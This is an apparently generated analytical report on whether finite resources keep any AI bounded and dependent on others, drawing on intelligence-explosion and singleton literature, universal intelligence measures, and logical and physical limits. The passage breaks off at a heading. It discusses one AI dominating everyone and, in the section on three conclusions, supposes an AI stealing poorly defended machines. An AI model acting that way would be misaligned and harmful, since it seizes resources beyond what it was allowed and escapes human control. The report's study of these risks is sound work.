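# Finite AI systems: whether one agent can be unlimited in capability, and whether it must rely on others

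## The argument, step by step, and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical machines that need space, power and time to compute, and systems that learn also need data. All of these are limited. Some writers expect a future of many AI systems that rely on one another and on people. One argument for this is that these limits make every system finite, and a finite system cannot do everything, so it needs help and therefore cannot leave everyone else behind. Other writers think it likely, or at least possible, that one system (or one tightly coordinated group) will improve itself until nothing else can compete with it.

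The idea of a runaway system goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. In a passage reproduced in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, he also said it was more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his reasoning about machine design doesn't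 depend on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the idea its best-known modern form. In 2008 he predicted a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in a sceptical essay, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*). "Local" is the contentious word, because it means that one place makes the gains while the rest of the world stays roughly where it was. That year he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long exchange of blog posts. The foreword to their collected debate gives the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky was more guarded than Good. He asked how much extra intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself, and he described a "fizzle" and a slower "combustion" as possible outcomes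 alongside an explosion.

Such a process might end in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. The debate now extends beyond a few theorists. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, August 2026) reported that leading AI developers say their technology has reached the point where machines begin to accelerate their own evolution.

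### The six steps

The case against the runaway system has no standard text, so this section reconstructs it from the work of several writers, who hold different parts of it for different reasons.

1. Every AI runs on finite matter, energy, time and data.
2. So its capability is bounded.
3. So it has weaknesses that it cannot remove alone.
4. Diverse methods and other agents cover these weaknesses most cheaply.
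5. So a capable AI will depend on others and cooperate with them.
6. So no single AI can leave all others behind.

Capability here means what a system can achieve across a stated set of tasks with stated resources. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. That definition leaves open whether a thousand copies of one program, all with the same goal, are one agent or a thousand, and the answer affects how much step 6 rules out. Yudkowsky writes "agency" rather than "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. Bostrom uses a broader definition, under which a population of separate individuals who all came to share the same fundamental values would count as one agency and could be a singleton. If such a group became more capable than everyone else, step 6 might be technically true but would not reassure anyone outside the group. Cooperation, in step 5, means joint action or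 exchange between agents whose goals differ, so copies that divide up work toward a shared goal are coordinating rather than cooperating.

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) studied the subject of steps 1 and 2. He surveyed self-improving software and analysed the computational limits on how far it can improve itself.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge comes closest to making the whole argument from scarcity. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, San Diego*, he asked why nature has never produced one super-organism that kills all the others and spreads everywhere. He answered partly that returns diminish, and partly that an organism with a finite energy budget has to take energy from one ability to give it to another, so it specialises. He expects similar pressures on AI, but he is not sure they will prevent everything from converging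 on a singleton, because AIs could coordinate so easily that what has kept empires small would no longer limit them.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the single "titanic mind" outright in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay also published in *Science*. They hold something like steps 4 to 6, but they base this on the claim that intelligence has always been social, and almost none of their argument depends on finite resources.

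In Palladium magazine's *God Hates Singletons*, editor Wolf Tivy defends step 6 on different grounds. He argues that no mind or state can stay unified for long. Once a power has no outside rival, its internal factions have no reason to hold together, and it breaks up.

Ryo, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gives a version of steps 3 and 5 in *All of Ryo's Comments + Replies*. Ryo holds that no agent can be entirely rational, since it always lacks some data, and that a strong agent should treat weaker ones well because it may one day meet an agent stronger than itself. Ryo grants that cooperation is not always the best policy.

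The argument has two starting claims, steps 1 and 4. Hardly anyone would dispute step 1. Step 4 is a claim about costs that steps 1 to 3 don't support. The other four steps are inferences, each marked by a "so", and each needs further support.

### Finite, bounded, unbounded, infinite

The argument's problems start at step 2. A quantity is finite if it has some definite size, however large. It is infinite if, at some moment, it has no finite value. Both words describe the quantity at a given moment, whereas "bounded" and "unbounded" describe its whole history. A quantity is bounded if it never exceeds some fixed level, however long the system runs or grows. It is unbounded if it is finite at every moment but eventually exceeds any given level.

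Every term in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on is finite. Yet the sequence is unbounded, meaning that its terms eventually exceed any finite number one picks.

The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on also rises for ever, with each term closing half of the remaining distance to 1. It never reaches 1, so it is bounded.

An AI that improves every year might be following either pattern, or some mixture. Its capability may have a limit even if it has improved steadily, and may have none even though it has been finite every year so far. We cannot tell from a short record, because a sequence that begins 1, 2, 3, 4 may continue to a million or level off at 5.

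This is enough to break the inference from step 1 to step 2, if step 1 means only that every AI has finite resources at any given time. Write $C(t)$ for an AI's capability at time $t$. Finite resources at each moment support this claim:

- for every time $t$ there is some level $M$ such that $C(t) \leq M$.

What step 2 requires is stronger:

- there is some level $M$ such that, for every time $t$, $C(t) \leq M$.

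The two claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". The weaker claim allows a new and higher $M$ each year, so the sequence 1, 2, 3, … satisfies it but violates the stronger claim, which requires a single $M$ for all years.

An AI that starts with one data centre and adds another every year always has a finite number of them. But if nothing ever stops it from building, the number will eventually pass any given level, and its capability might rise too. So the step from "finite now" to "bounded" needs a further premise, that there is some total of resources the AI will never exceed, however long it keeps acquiring them.

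With that premise, the inference nearly works. Suppose that an AI's resources never exceed a total $R$, that any given stock of resources supports only a finite level of capability, and that more resources never lower the achievable level. Then the AI's capability never exceeds the level it could achieve with all of $R$, so its capability is bounded and step 2 holds.

If the capability in question is a running total, the limit on future resources has to cover the total over the machine's whole life. Fixing the machine's size is not enough, because a bounded rate can still add up to an unbounded total over endless time. For example, a machine that draws one kilowatt uses a thousand kilowatt-hours in a thousand hours. Its power is bounded, but its total energy use is unbounded if it runs forever. Likewise, a machine that proves ten theorems a day has a bounded rate but, given endless days and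 endless supplies, an unbounded total.

Capability can also be bounded for reasons other than a lack of resources. No system can score more than 100 per cent on an exam, whatever its hardware. In Yudkowsky's "fizzle" case, an AI that invests an amount of work $w$ in improving itself gets back only $\log(w)$. If it reinvests the gain, it gets $\log(w + \log(w))$, and so on. With $w = 100$ and natural logarithms, the sequence runs 4.605, 4.650, 4.651 and then barely moves. Poor returns keep it below 5 however many times the AI repeats the loop.

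None of this shows where the ceiling (the level at which a capability stops rising) is. Toby Ord makes this point about mathematical models of self-improving AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some of these models contain a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date, but Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes this will happen. People in the field expect the model to stop fitting before then, perhaps because capability levels off. If it levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the model may still have described most of the climb correctly. A ceiling far above human ability would make step 2 true but would not be very reassuring.

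### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The six steps contain three conclusions of very different strength: no AI is omnipotent, every AI needs others, and no AI can dominate. These can seem like a single conclusion, that finite AI is limited AI, but someone can accept any one of them and reject the next.

The easiest conclusion to establish is that no AI is omnipotent, and it doesn't require step 2. If a finite stock of resources supports only finite capability, then an AI with finite resources at every moment is never infinitely capable, even if its capability grows without bound. But this conclusion does very little to counter the writers whom the argument is meant to answer, because the capabilities they describe are all finite. Good spoke of a machine far beyond any human being. Yudkowsky speaks of a process that could end up "vastly exceeding human intelligence". Bostrom's singleton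 needs enough power to overcome its rivals.

The fact that every AI has limits does not imply that every AI needs others. A hermit has limits too, but manages without company, partly by leaving many things undone. Some tasks may also be beyond every agent, in which case nobody else can help. Step 3 therefore supports the conclusion only if an AI's weaknesses matter to its goals and somebody else can make up for them. Step 4 adds that outside help takes fewer resources than the AI's own efforts, but it groups together "diverse methods and other agents", and an AI could have the first without the second. Evans and colleagues themselves describe agents that copy themselves, let the copies specialise, give them subtasks and then recombine the results. Bostrom notes that a superintelligent singleton could use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity. Either way, a finite system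 could use many methods, as step 4 recommends, without needing an independent partner.

Need does not always lead to cooperation, either. An AI that needs more computing power might buy it, but Yudkowsky points out that, depending on its preferences and the society around it, it might do better to steal poorly defended machines. Step 5 therefore requires the alternatives to exchange to be worse, and whether they are depends on power and enforcement as much as on scarcity.

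The conclusion people care about most, that no AI can dominate, is also the hardest to derive from the premises, because dominance is a comparison between agents. Suppose one AI's capability grows from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on, while another's, on the same scale, grows from 500 to 750 to 875 and so on. Both are bounded, the first by 1 and the second by 1,000, but the second is always 1,000 times as capable as the first. Whether that lead would let it overpower everyone else, even combined, depends on what the capability can do in the world, which we can't infer from the fact that both systems are finite.

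Dependence doesn't rule out dominance either. Kings depended on farmers for food and still ruled them. Bostrom allows for a singleton that contains an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so a world full of specialisation and exchange could still have a single power at the top. Getting from step 5 to step 6 requires showing that the others can withhold something the leading AI cannot replace or take, and that they would manage to withhold it together.

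Tivy, on the other hand, rejects the whole argument from scarcity but still believes that no AI can dominate. He thinks a would-be singleton would fail even with all the resources in the world, because its parts would turn on one another. If he is right, step 6 holds even if steps 1 to 5 fail. His version offers people little safety, though, because he expects humanity's successors to keep struggling among themselves and thinks that AI, if it works, will cause human extinction. Evans and colleagues are more hopeful about a world of many agents. They warn that fear of a single all-powerful AI leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", and they would rather see the effort go into institutions for such a world. Their advice is sound only if it is true, or at least very likely, that no AI can dominate, which doesn't follow from AI being finite or even from every AI needing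 partners.

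## What "infinitely capable" could mean

Whether a capability can be infinite, or even unbounded, depends on how it is measured. A student's exam score can't exceed 100 per cent, but the number of questions she answers between mistakes has no such limit. Researchers measure AI systems in both ways. Step 2 of the argument, which infers bounded capability from finite resources, looks quite different depending on whether the scale has a maximum.

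### A measure with a maximum

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a formal measure meant to cover any agent at all. They began with a definition in words: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. Their formula is

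$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, treated as a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) for every possible history so far.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, pronounced "upsilon of pi", is that agent's universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour a computer program can describe. Legg and Hutter add the restriction that the rewards in an environment never total more than 1, however long the agent stays in it.
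- $\mu$ is one environment in that set, and the $\Sigma$ sign means that we add up the results for all of them.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for more.

In one of their environments, the agent chooses up or down in each round and earns $2^{-k}$ in round $k$ if its choice differs from the previous one. Even an agent that gets every round right earns at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, so its total never exceeds 1. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in the chess environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low.

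The score has a maximum because the rewards and the weights are both limited. No agent can expect a total reward of more than 1 from any environment. Each weight, $2^{-K}$, is the chance of producing one particular program of $K$ bits by tossing a coin for each bit. Legg and Hutter use a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so no series of tosses can produce two different programs, and the weights add up to at most 1. The weighted sum of the rewards therefore can't exceed 1.

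AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore treats it more as a formal definition than as an algorithm.

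This ceiling doesn't depend on limited resources. AIXI has unlimited computation and still can't score more than 1. Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of the measure because we don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. So step 2 is true on this measure, but it would also be true of an agent with infinite resources.

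Finite agents can also score very close to the maximum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, on a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, a finite table listing AIXI's choices for the first $k$ steps comes as close to the maximum as one likes if $k$ is large enough. Such a table is hardly practical. If the agent can receive ten different signals at each step, there are $10^{100}$ possible histories after a hundred steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

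Leike and Hutter also found a serious defect. The value of $K$ depends on which universal computer the programs are written for, and for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of computer brings its score close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The maximum exists whichever computer is chosen, but there seems to be no neutral fact about which agents come near it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors at Google DeepMind include Legg and Hutter, still treats AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence, which ever stronger systems could approach from below.

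### Perfect play

The formula still works if $E$ is a much smaller set of environments, an option that *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used very small worlds to ask whether intelligence could rise without limit. In a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe, a player who knows the optimal strategy can't improve. Faster hardware would only produce the same moves sooner. Hutter concluded that intelligence could not explode in this world even if computing speed did.

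Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the move that guarantees the best result. No existing computer can do this. Hutter thought there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect player of Go. So chess programs can keep improving for a very long time, but perfect play is the limit. Any players who reached it could differ only in speed and in the information available to them.

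He then showed that this ceiling is easy to remove. If perfect play scores 1 and a program's score $I$ rises steadily towards it, one can publish $1/(1-I)$ instead of $I$. A score of 0.9 then becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100, and 0.999 becomes 1,000. The published number goes to infinity as the program approaches perfection, although the new scale changes nothing about the program or its games. Hutter found the original scale more plausible, because a player who scores 1 on it doesn't seem infinitely better than one who scores 0.001.

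Hutter was much less sure about the real world. Universal intelligence is bounded there too, so perhaps no intelligence explosion is possible, but this depends on how far people are below the maximum. He doubted that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, though he could not rule it out. He also suggested that among very advanced agents, a tiny difference in score might decide who survives or holds power.

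The weights in the formula make this suggestion more plausible than it sounds. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Any single environment above 100 bits has a weight of less than $10^{-30}$, so if one of them were a struggle for control of the world's computing power, winning it would add less than that to the agent's score. A low limit on an agent's score therefore doesn't imply a low limit on what it could do to everyone else.

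### Measures that can reach infinity

Ord, whose *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supplied the earlier point about ceilings, has a case in which a capability measure could actually reach infinity without anything strange happening. Engineers often describe a machine by its mean time between failures, which is how long it runs on average before something goes wrong. For a system that does one task after another, we can count in tasks and divide 1 by the error rate:

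| Errors per task | Success rate | Average tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 0 | 100% | infinite |

This is Hutter's $1/(1-I)$ with the success rate as $I$, but here the last row is possible. A program that only adds two single-digit numbers can get all hundred sums right, and it will never fail unless the hardware breaks. Its tasks per failure are infinite, but nobody would call it infinitely capable.

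Ord compares this to the distinction in physics between coordinate and essential singularities. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that this was a coordinate singularity, which came only from the coordinates in use. An essential singularity, like the one at the black hole's centre, remains whatever coordinates one chooses. The infinity in the table is harmless, like a coordinate singularity, because the success rate is just reaching 100 per cent.

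The same point applies to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. If the AI's success rate is plotted against the time each task takes a person, the curve falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the point where it crosses 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes.

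The link with failure rates comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He found that METR's data fit a simple model about as well as they fit METR's own curve. In his model, an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, with minutes measured in human working time. The horizon then behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If the horizon is $h$, the AI completes a task of length $t$ with probability

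$$2^{-t/h}$$

Under Ord's model, an AI with a horizon of one working day has a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work, and a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, it would be limited to tasks roughly 1/700 as long as its horizon. An AI with a 16-hour horizon would be that reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute and a half. Ord offers the model as a rough fit to one set of tasks, and he doesn't know whether it applies to others.

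On this model, an AI has an infinite horizon only if its failure rate is exactly zero, so it would complete tasks of any length with certainty. But by definition, a 50% horizon is infinite if the success rate never drops to 50%, however long the task. An AI whose success rate fell as tasks got longer but levelled off at 60% would therefore have an infinite 50% horizon, even though it would still fail four long tasks in ten.

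Even perfect reliability would cover only tasks like those in METR's collection, which are mostly software work that a program can score. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists abilities that such a system might still lack, such as creativity, learning on the job, and learning from few examples. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power. METR also couldn't report an infinite time horizon, because its longest tasks take people about 16 hours and it doesn't use them to estimate longer horizons.

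### Linear and exponential progress

The choice of scale can also change how fast progress appears. Chess players' Elo ratings are logarithmic. Leaving draws aside, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1 of winning, and each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. A program that gains 100 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against an opponent who stays the same grow exponentially, multiplying by ten every four years. Ord notes that papers sometimes contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, though the chess progress could equally be called exponential.

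Time horizons have a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for an AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but a steady rate of doubling needn't mean that AI has been gaining ability at a steady rate.

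Some facts stay the same when the scale changes. Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Elo and winning odds are similar, so people who disagree about whether chess progress is linear or exponential can still agree on whether it is unbounded. The success rate and the number of tasks per failure are not similar, because the success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A measure of one ability is also not necessarily similar to a measure of many. Ord suggests that a system's computing efficiency might rise without limit while its performance stops improving on tasks whose answers nobody can reliably grade. Step 2 can therefore be true of a system on one scale and false on another.

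### Universal machines and growing memory

Computers have a property, universality, that can sound like infinite capability. Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936) describes machines that each have a control unit, which follows a finite list of rules, and a tape, on which the machine reads and writes symbols. Some of these machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other such machine step by step when given a description of it on the tape. On the usual view, a universal machine can therefore compute anything that any mechanical procedure can compute, although its control unit is small and never changes.

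It can do so only with unlimited tape and time. Take a machine with 10 internal states and a tape of 20 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. Its 10 states, 20 possible positions on the tape and $2^{20}$ possible tape patterns give about 210 million possible situations. If it runs for more steps than that without stopping, it must have returned to an earlier situation and will loop forever. Computer scientists know this well, and Ord mentions in a footnote that Turing machines can do no more than look-up tables once everything is finite.

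Universality concerns which computations a machine could carry out with unlimited time and memory, while capability concerns what it gets done with the time and memory it has. With enough added memory, a home computer from the 1980s could run any program that a modern data centre runs, but it might need thousands of years to finish. Neither machine would finish computing a perfect chess strategy, although both could run a program for it.

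A finite agent with a growing external memory is a harder case for step 2. A child who has learned long multiplication knows a short list of rules and can multiply numbers of any length, as long as she has enough time and somebody keeps supplying paper. Two 10-digit numbers take 100 single-digit multiplications and two million-digit numbers take a trillion, but her brain stays the same size.

This is an exception to the inference from "finite now" to "bounded", but not to the repaired version of step 2. That version assumes a total of resources that the agent will never exceed, and external memory such as paper and disks counts toward the total. But an agent that stores its work on somebody else's machines might have no limit of its own and still depend on their owner. Step 2 would then fail, while the dependence in step 5 would hold.

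The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge in general can grow without bound. He says people can keep creating better explanations, but will always know only a finite amount, with infinitely more left to discover. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in a remark that Ord quotes, found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Deutsch's view is compatible with that remark, because he holds that knowledge is finite at every point in its growth.

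The difficulty for Deutsch is storage. A memory of $n$ bits can hold only $2^n$ different contents. An agent could erase old knowledge to make room for new, but after $2^n$ different contents it would have to repeat itself. Knowledge can therefore grow without bound only if memory does. Deutsch would presumably reply that better knowledge turns useless matter into resources, as nuclear physics did with uranium, so any limit on resources can later be raised. Whether that can continue forever is a question about physics that we can't settle by analyzing the concept of knowledge.

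Deutsch also uses universality to argue that no AI could understand anything that people could not, in principle, also understand, since people can extend their memory and speed with machines. He may be right, but in the same sense an old home computer, given enough memory, can compute anything a data centre can. Being able to reach the same results as a rival is not much help if it takes a thousand years longer.

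### Tasks and resources

Because so much depends on the measure, this report now treats capability as relative to stated tasks and resources, including time, computing power, memory and any help from others. Any comparison of two systems' capability must therefore specify both the tasks and the resources. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current or future human interest. No system can be infinitely capable on a fixed list of tasks, since the most it can do is complete the whole list every time.

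The resources can matter as much as the tasks. Suppose two players both play perfect chess, but one takes a second over each move and the other takes a year. They are equally capable without a clock, but if each has two hours for the game, the slower player runs out of time on its first move and loses.

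## The limits that logic and physics set on any finite system

Step 2 of the argument requires limits that no amount of growth can remove, and logic and physics do set such limits. But to support the later steps, these limits would also have to stop an AI near human ability or constrain a single AI more than they constrain a group.

### Questions that no program can always answer

The best-known logical limit is the halting problem, which goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. No checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. If somebody wrote such a checker, we could use it to build a second program that reads any program's text and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. If we give the second program its own text, it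 does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker is wrong whichever answer it gives.

So no AI can answer every question of this kind, whatever its hardware. But the proof shows only that each checker fails on some programs, and others are easy to check. A program that counts down from ten will clearly finish, and the small machine described earlier must soon either stop or loop.

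Rice's theorem extends the halting problem to almost every question about what programs do. It rules out a method that answers such a question for every program, but an AI that needs predictable successors can still write them in a way that makes them easy to check, as engineers already do with some safety-critical software. The essayist Reginald Raye therefore goes too far in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* by inferring from the theorem that one superintelligence can find out what another will do only by simulating it, which takes at least as much computation as running it.

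### The price of predicting everything

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) contains a similar result about prediction. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s generated by some program and keeps guessing the next digit. The sequence's complexity is again the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The predictor learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed his predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and still found that each one fails on some sequence. Running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its guess produces such a sequence.

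The program for this contrary sequence is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits, its contrary sequence must have a complexity above $n$ bits, because the predictor cannot learn it. The predictor must therefore have a complexity of about $n$ bits or more. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly more complex than $n$ bits can learn all of these sequences.

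No short program can learn to predict everything, but a much more general program can still be small. A predictor for all sequences of up to a million bits needs roughly a million bits itself, which is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Even a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that looks for repetition will learn a string of a million random digits that repeats forever.

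Sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to generate. Legg proved that one fixed, simple predictor can learn any sequence for which some program, at least from some point on, always reaches the $n$th digit in fewer than $2^n$ steps. Any sequence that defeats this predictor must therefore take at least $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th digit for infinitely many $n$. For the hundredth digit, that would be about $10^{30}$ steps, so nothing in nature is likely to produce many digits of such a sequence. Legg's simple predictor would also be too slow to be practical, so real agents will run out of time long before they reach the limit his theorem describes.

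He also concluded that beyond a complexity he put at around 1,000 bits, no fixed set of mathematical axioms can prove that any particular predictor can learn all sequences up to that complexity. He inferred that people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. An AI designing its successor would have the same problem and would have to use time and computing power on tests.

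### Predicting other agents and oneself

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) found limits on prediction that don't depend on computers. They apply to any device, including instruments, memories and forecasters, that we can set up with a yes-or-no question about the universe and that later gives an answer. The device is part of the universe, so some of these questions are about the device itself. It can't correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" Every device therefore has something it can't reliably predict, even with unlimited computing power in a deterministic universe without chaos or quantum effects.

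Wolpert's second theorem is about two devices, Alice and Bob, that we can set up independently in any way we like. We ask Bob whether Alice will answer yes, and we ask Alice whether Bob will answer no. If Bob says yes and is right, then Alice says yes, which is wrong because Bob didn't say no. If Bob says no and is right, then Alice says no, which is wrong because Bob did say no. They can't both be right, so no two such devices can be guaranteed to predict each other.

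The theorem rules out only perfect prediction in both directions, so it still allows an AI that outwits everyone else. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, notes that in a set of such devices, at most one can infer all the others, so one agent could predict everybody while remaining unpredictable to them. The theorems also concern guaranteed success on every possible question, which an agent may not need. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster without knowing every move she will make. For any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and Wolpert points out that we often care only about a particular set of questions, so the limits may not matter.

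An agent also has trouble modelling a world that contains it. A complete map of a city, if kept in that city, would have to include a map of the map, and so on. Similarly, an agent with $n$ bits of memory can't keep a separate record of its own $n$ bits and of everything else, so it has to leave things out or take advantage of regularities. Raye infers that a superintelligence could never fully audit its own reasoning or verify that a successor had kept what mattered about it.

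This problem is especially severe for AIXI, which considers only computable worlds but isn't computable itself, so it can't consider any world that contains it. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension of the theory allows agents to reason about worlds that contain agents like themselves. Ordinary agents get by with rough models of themselves. For example, a nurse can plan for being tired at the end of a night shift without modelling her neurons.

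### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast starts at $e$ and doubles every $T$ days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches $E$. The forecast then lasts for

$$t = T \log_2 (E/e)$$

days. Take a doubling time of 2 days and a tolerance of 3.2°C, both chosen for illustration. If our instruments have an error of 0.1°C, the error doubles five times before it reaches 3.2°C, so the forecast lasts 10 days. Better instruments have this effect:

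| Starting error | Improvement in precision | Useful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | none | 10 days |
| 0.01°C | 10 times | 17 days |
| 0.0001°C | 1,000 times | 30 days |
| 0.0000001°C | 1 million times | 50 days |

A forecast for a year ahead would require measurements about $10^{53}$ times as precise as the ones we started with. Raye adds that quantum effects limit how small measurement error can be. So no amount of intelligence would allow an AI to forecast the weather on a given afternoon many years from now.

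A finite system could still do a lot within these limits. Averages can be predictable when details aren't, which is how we know that London will be warmer next July than next January. An agent that can act also doesn't need to predict as far ahead. For example, a cyclist stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes, without forecasting the whole ride.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

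The physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit is to reset it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1. Physics doesn't let the difference between those two pasts disappear, so it passes into the random motion of nearby molecules as heat. The minimum heat per bit is

$$k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is now the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. A computer that draws one gigawatt uses a billion joules a second, so at Landauer's bound it could erase about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$ bits a second.

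Real chips use far more energy than this minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the energy for one 16-bit arithmetic operation at about 150 femtojoules, or $1.5 \times 10^{-13}$ joules. That is about 50 million times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, though this ratio overstates the gap because a single operation erases many bits. As *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains, a chip can lose as much as one bit at every logic gate. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, it could have received any of three pairs of inputs, and the chip no longer has a record of which.

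Estimates of how many bits an operation erases vary enormously. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, suggests $N \log N$ bits for numbers of $N$ bits, which gives 64 for a 16-bit operation. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a very efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation. If that number grows with the square of the number of bits, a 16-bit operation would need between 480 and 48,000. Assuming that each switch erases one bit, the possible improvement is:

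| Bits erased per operation | Landauer minimum, in joules | Possible improvement on 150 femtojoules |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{-19}$ | about $10^6$ |
| 480 | $1.4 \times 10^{-18}$ | about $10^5$ |
| 48,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $10^3$ |

So there are between three and six powers of ten of efficiency left to gain. Chips have improved since 2023, but Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of AI chips doubles about every 2.7 years, so three years at that pace would use up only a third of one power of ten. The table also leaves out the energy used to move data, so real chips have more to gain than it shows. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 600 femtojoules, four times as much as the arithmetic.

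Today's silicon technology will probably stop improving sooner. Its transistors need 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum energy to hold a bit reliably, and the chip also needs energy to charge the wires between them. Accounting for both, Ho and colleagues estimate that chips can become at most about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, chips would reach that limit in about 20 years. The estimate is rough because the range for the transistors alone spans more than a factor of 1,000.

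Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so it doesn't limit computation as such. A NOT operation turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and the bound sets no minimum on the energy it uses. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any computation using only reversible operations like this one. Nobody has built a practical AI chip this way, but such a chip could in principle go below every figure in the table.

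### The most that a kilogram can compute

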